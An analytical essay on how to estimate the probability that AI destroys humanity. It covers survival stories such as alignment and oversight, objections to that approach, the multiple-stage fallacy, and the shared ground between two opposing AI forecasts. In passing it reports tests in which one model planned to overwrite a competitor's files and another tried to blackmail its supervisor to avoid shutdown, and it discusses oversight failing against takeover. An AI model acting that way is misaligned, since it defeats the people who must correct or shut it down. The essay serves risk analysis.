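| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | People disagree about the danger; AI is profitable; nobody can stop the race alone |
| Alignment | The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | AI and people will compete for resources and control; present methods are weak |
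| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that want to destroy humanity | Every check can fail; new abilities may outrun safety work |

They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their private lives. Their numbers cover a few thousand years and so aren't comparable with Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% by 2070.

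The long period makes some of the obstacles much larger. A ban would have to last for millennia. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one way to bring about a ban, and mention that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But they note that air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year without a ban on the devices that cause it. Oversight has to be almost perfect because small risks accumulate. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years.

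Alignment requires less than people often assume. A system that cared only about mathematics, or that left for space, would be enough. But companies could not use such a system, so they would build another that they could use.

### Their estimates

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes have to line up for an accident to happen. Writing T, C, A and O for the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, the chance of destruction is

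P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

They try this on several invented characters. Each story's column gives the chance that the story works if the earlier ones have failed.

| Character | T | C | A | O | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
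| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Their discussion contains two slips. A hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance should get a risk of 32% to 81%, but they give 24% to 81%. They also write that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. It is only about three times as high, and 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's.

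Their main conclusion doesn't depend on either number. If you think there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will save us, then to keep the total risk below 5% you must also think that alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working if neither plateau does. They regard this as a strong opinion, given the obstacles.

Giving alignment and oversight a 50% chance each produces that 75% only if oversight still has a 50% chance of working after alignment has failed. If developers fail to give systems good goals because they can't tell what goals a system has, they will also struggle to detect bad goals. If oversight has a 20% chance in that situation, the chance that at least one of the two works is 60%, and the total risk rises from 5% to 8%.

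Cappelen and colleagues call the obstacles to the four stories "structurally independent", but later admit that the obstacles to alignment and oversight overlap. Their formula allows for this because each estimate takes the earlier failures as given, but only if the person filling it in makes the estimates that way.

When one layer of protection works, it can also make another less likely to work. In one example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

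### Objections to the survival stories

Estimating AI risk from a list of survival stories treats every future missing from the list as a catastrophe. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that this makes the result an upper bound on the risk. Estimating the risk from a list of ways AI could destroy humanity treats every missing future as survival, so the result is a lower bound. Dung argues that adding an "anything else" story doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of.

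Dung recommends doing both calculations. If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one bound is wrong. This is a useful check, but passing it is weak evidence that the estimates are right when the same person made both sets. Someone who overestimates how likely people are to notice failures in time will set both bounds too low.

His example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of them strong enough to overcome the rest. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story but doubt that they have missed much else. They compare their list to a list of reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend doesn't come, the reason will usually be on the list. The comparison is a little generous, because the party list draws on long experience, which we don't have of humanity surviving extremely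 powerful AI.

Their reply also includes a simple model in which many AI systems, some aligned and some not, bargain over the world's resources. Humanity survives with whatever share the aligned systems get, whereas with a single system its survival would depend on that one being aligned. They warn that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, or that the aligned ones might be weaker. The model also assumes that some systems will be aligned even if others aren't. If developers train them all in much the same way, they could easily all be misaligned, and having many systems would then not protect humanity.

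The four stories can also make the risk look too low. The obstacles to alignment and oversight mostly concern the goals of AI systems, so someone who estimates how likely those layers are to fail may overlook the risk of a terrorist using an obedient system.

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, thinks the obstacles to alignment are weaker than they look. Countries have conflicting goals, favour their own people and prepare for war, but that alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity. A father wants some money and power to look after his children, but not as much as possible at any cost. The case for concern needs the stronger claim that for many goals, a system's best option is to pursue power even if doing so destroys humanity. Svarc also notes that half of the alignment failures in a spreadsheet cited by proponents of that case predate the training method they are criticising.

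Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because they are comparably strong, and that people and a vastly more powerful AI would not be. They also cite newer tests, in which one model planned to replace a competitor's files with its own and another tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. These results strengthen their evidence, but they belong with the other misbehaviour in tests because they depend on the same premise, that tests predict what later models will do in real use.

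Svarc's objection about power is almost the same as Thorstad's objection to Carlsmith. An optimist who has already lowered her estimate because of Thorstad shouldn't lower it again because of Svarc.

### Does multiplying stages understate the risk?

Yudkowsky has criticised arguments that make an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages and multiplying their probabilities. People call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The multiplication is valid, but people tend to make three mistakes when they estimate the probabilities. They avoid very high numbers, they treat stages as necessary when the event could happen without them, and they forget that each stage's probability should assume the earlier stages have happened.

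The largest errors can come from estimating the probability of a later stage without assuming that the earlier stages have happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a rail strike next week, which would stop every train from Monday to Friday, and otherwise all the trains will run. The chance that they run on all five days is 50%. Someone who multiplies the five daily probabilities of 50% gets about 3%. But if the trains run on Monday there is no strike, so the probabilities for the other four days should be 100%.

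The same can happen with AI. If people had built power-seeking systems and those systems had already done enormous damage, we would have learned something about how well people correct failures. An estimate for the next stage that ignores this will probably be too low.

People who distrust scenarios of doom rightly point out that a detailed story can seem more probable than it is. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. Some estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off diplomatic relations with it. They gave a higher probability than others gave to a break in relations for any reason, though every case of the longer story is also a case of the shorter one. A vivid account of an AI takeover may mislead readers in the same way, and so may a vivid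 account of a technological paradise.

Long lists of paths can also inflate the estimated risk. If people rarely give any path less than 5%, a list of twenty independent paths will usually produce a total of at least 64%, however far-fetched the paths are.

Neither complaint favours one side in general. The survival-story calculation, for example, multiplies the chances that each way of saving humanity fails. A pessimist who gives each of the four layers a 99% chance of failing gets a 96% risk, but if she hesitates to go above 90% and uses that for each layer, she gets 66%. Dividing a layer in two lowers the result further. When the moderate optimist adds Dung's fifth story, also with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.1%.

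It helps to estimate how likely the whole claim is before splitting it into stages, then compare that estimate with the one the stages give together. If they differ a lot, one can look for the stage that caused the difference.

### Striking out what both sides grant

Premises that both sides accept can't explain their disagreement. The dispute between *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* is a useful example. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and then becomes superintelligent. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), who come from both sides, list eleven points on which they agree. Asterisk magazine published the statement on its blog in November. At a two-day workshop that July, some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised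 to find none.

Much of the statement concerns strong AGI, defined there as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. The table lists some of the shared points and the remaining disputes.

| Both sides grant | Still in dispute |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | Whether strong AGI is likely within a decade |
| Strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal | Whether building it requires slow feedback from the real world |
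| AI may soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How far benchmark scores are from real usefulness |
| Nobody has solved alignment, and it should not be the only defence | Whether other kinds of control would be enough for strong AGI |
| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether AI that does AI research would lead to an explosion of progress |

This leaves considerably less to argue about. Because Narayanan and Kapoor have signed a statement that systems will go on being misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, they can't cite the good behaviour of present models as evidence that alignment is nearly solved, and the other side can't cite misalignment in present models against them. The AI Futures Project's list of six disputed theses covers much of the remaining disagreement, including whether there are strict speed limits on AI progress and whether control without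 alignment is enough.

Striking out a premise is safe when comparing two people, but not when estimating the risk. Suppose that A and B both start with odds of catastrophe of 1:4, and both think one argument has a likelihood ratio of 3. They disagree about another, to which A gives a ratio of 0.5 and B gives 2. Their final odds are

A: 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.375, or 27%

B: 0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5, or 60%

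B's odds are four times A's with or without the shared argument, so the argument doesn't explain why they disagree. But leaving it out would change A's estimate to 11% and B's to 33%, which aren't what they believe. The comparison should therefore omit the argument from the list of disputes but include it in both totals.

Both sides also have to give the shared claim the same likelihood ratio. If they don't, the ratio is still in dispute and has to stay on the list.

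An event that both sides predicted doesn't favor either one. The joint statement says that AI systems could match or beat the best humans on all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even those with AGI in their name, such as ARC-AGI-3. That would be impressive progress, but it would hardly distinguish the two views.

Points that both sides agree on can also become outdated. The signatories expected AI before strong AGI to work mostly as a tool, unable to operate alone for long periods. The hundreds of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 don't fit that description very well, so both sides would need to reconsider it.

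A comparison can leave out a claim as shared only if everyone being compared accepts it. Belrose and Pope, who think AI is easy to control, might well reject the claim that alignment is unsolved, so a comparison that includes them can't leave it out.

The statement also identifies a crux, which is whether strong AGI will arrive and people will deploy it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if this happens, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively. The three signatories who co-wrote *AI 2027* gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. An optimist who relies on continuity with past technologies is therefore also relying on a forecast about strong AGI.

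### Rules for a fair verdict

The same rule for splitting premises must apply to both cases, as it did for their maps, and it must also cover paths and safeguards. If a worried person may divide misuse into biological weapons, cyberattacks and dictatorship, an optimist may divide oversight into monitoring, testing and shutdown. Both must then say which of their items would fail together.

A second analyst, ideally one who leans the other way on AI risk, should draw both maps without seeing the first analyst's. She needs only the exact claim, the end date, the splitting rule and the sources. If the two analysts find different shared premises, they can discuss the difference and correct their maps, but they should keep the original versions so that readers can see how much depended on who did the work. Two analysts who have read the same authors are not fully independent, so their agreement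 is only modest support for the maps.

Analysts should use ranges instead of single numbers, and how they combine the ranges matters. Suppose an analyst thinks a 10% and a 90% chance of failure are equally likely for each of the four survival stories. If her doubts about the four are unrelated, the average risk is 6.25%, the same as if she had written 50% for each. But her median estimate is only 0.8%, because most combinations of high and low values give a product below 1%.

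In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that using distributions in this way moves the estimate towards the low end. Given his assumptions about the structure of the risk, he is right about the most likely situation. But the average usually matters more for a decision, because it includes the one combination in sixteen in which the risk is 66%.

If the doubts are connected, so that a single premise determines whether all four stories have a 10% or a 90% chance of failing, the average risk is 33%, more than five times as high. So when the analyst varies a shared premise, all the estimates that depend on it have to change together. Herrington's tool also lets users label a set of estimates as an inside view, based on their own detailed model, or an outside view, which allows for the model being wrong. Publishing both would be sensible.

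Averaging the two sides' conclusions is a poor way to weigh the cases. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. If one side is right about a shared premise, the true risk is near that side's estimate, and an estimate halfway between the two may describe a world that nobody expects.

The verdict should also name the premise whose reversal would flip it. Suppose the verdict is that the risk is below 5%. The analyst puts the risk at 1% if people notice and correct dangerous failures in time, and at 30% if they don't. With p for the probability that they do, the total is

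p × 1% + (1 − p) × 30%

This equals 5% when p is about 86%. Someone who is 90% sure that people will correct failures gets 3.9%, and someone who is 80% sure gets 6.8%. The verdict therefore depends on a difference of opinion that most people would call small.

The analyst should reverse each doubtful premise in turn and check whether the verdict changes. Premises that a single event could overturn, such as continuity with past technologies and the success of training, should also be reversed together. If the verdict stays the same under every reversal that either side considers plausible, it is fairly secure. If one reversal changes it, the analyst should state that premise beside the verdict, along with the probability at which the verdict changes.
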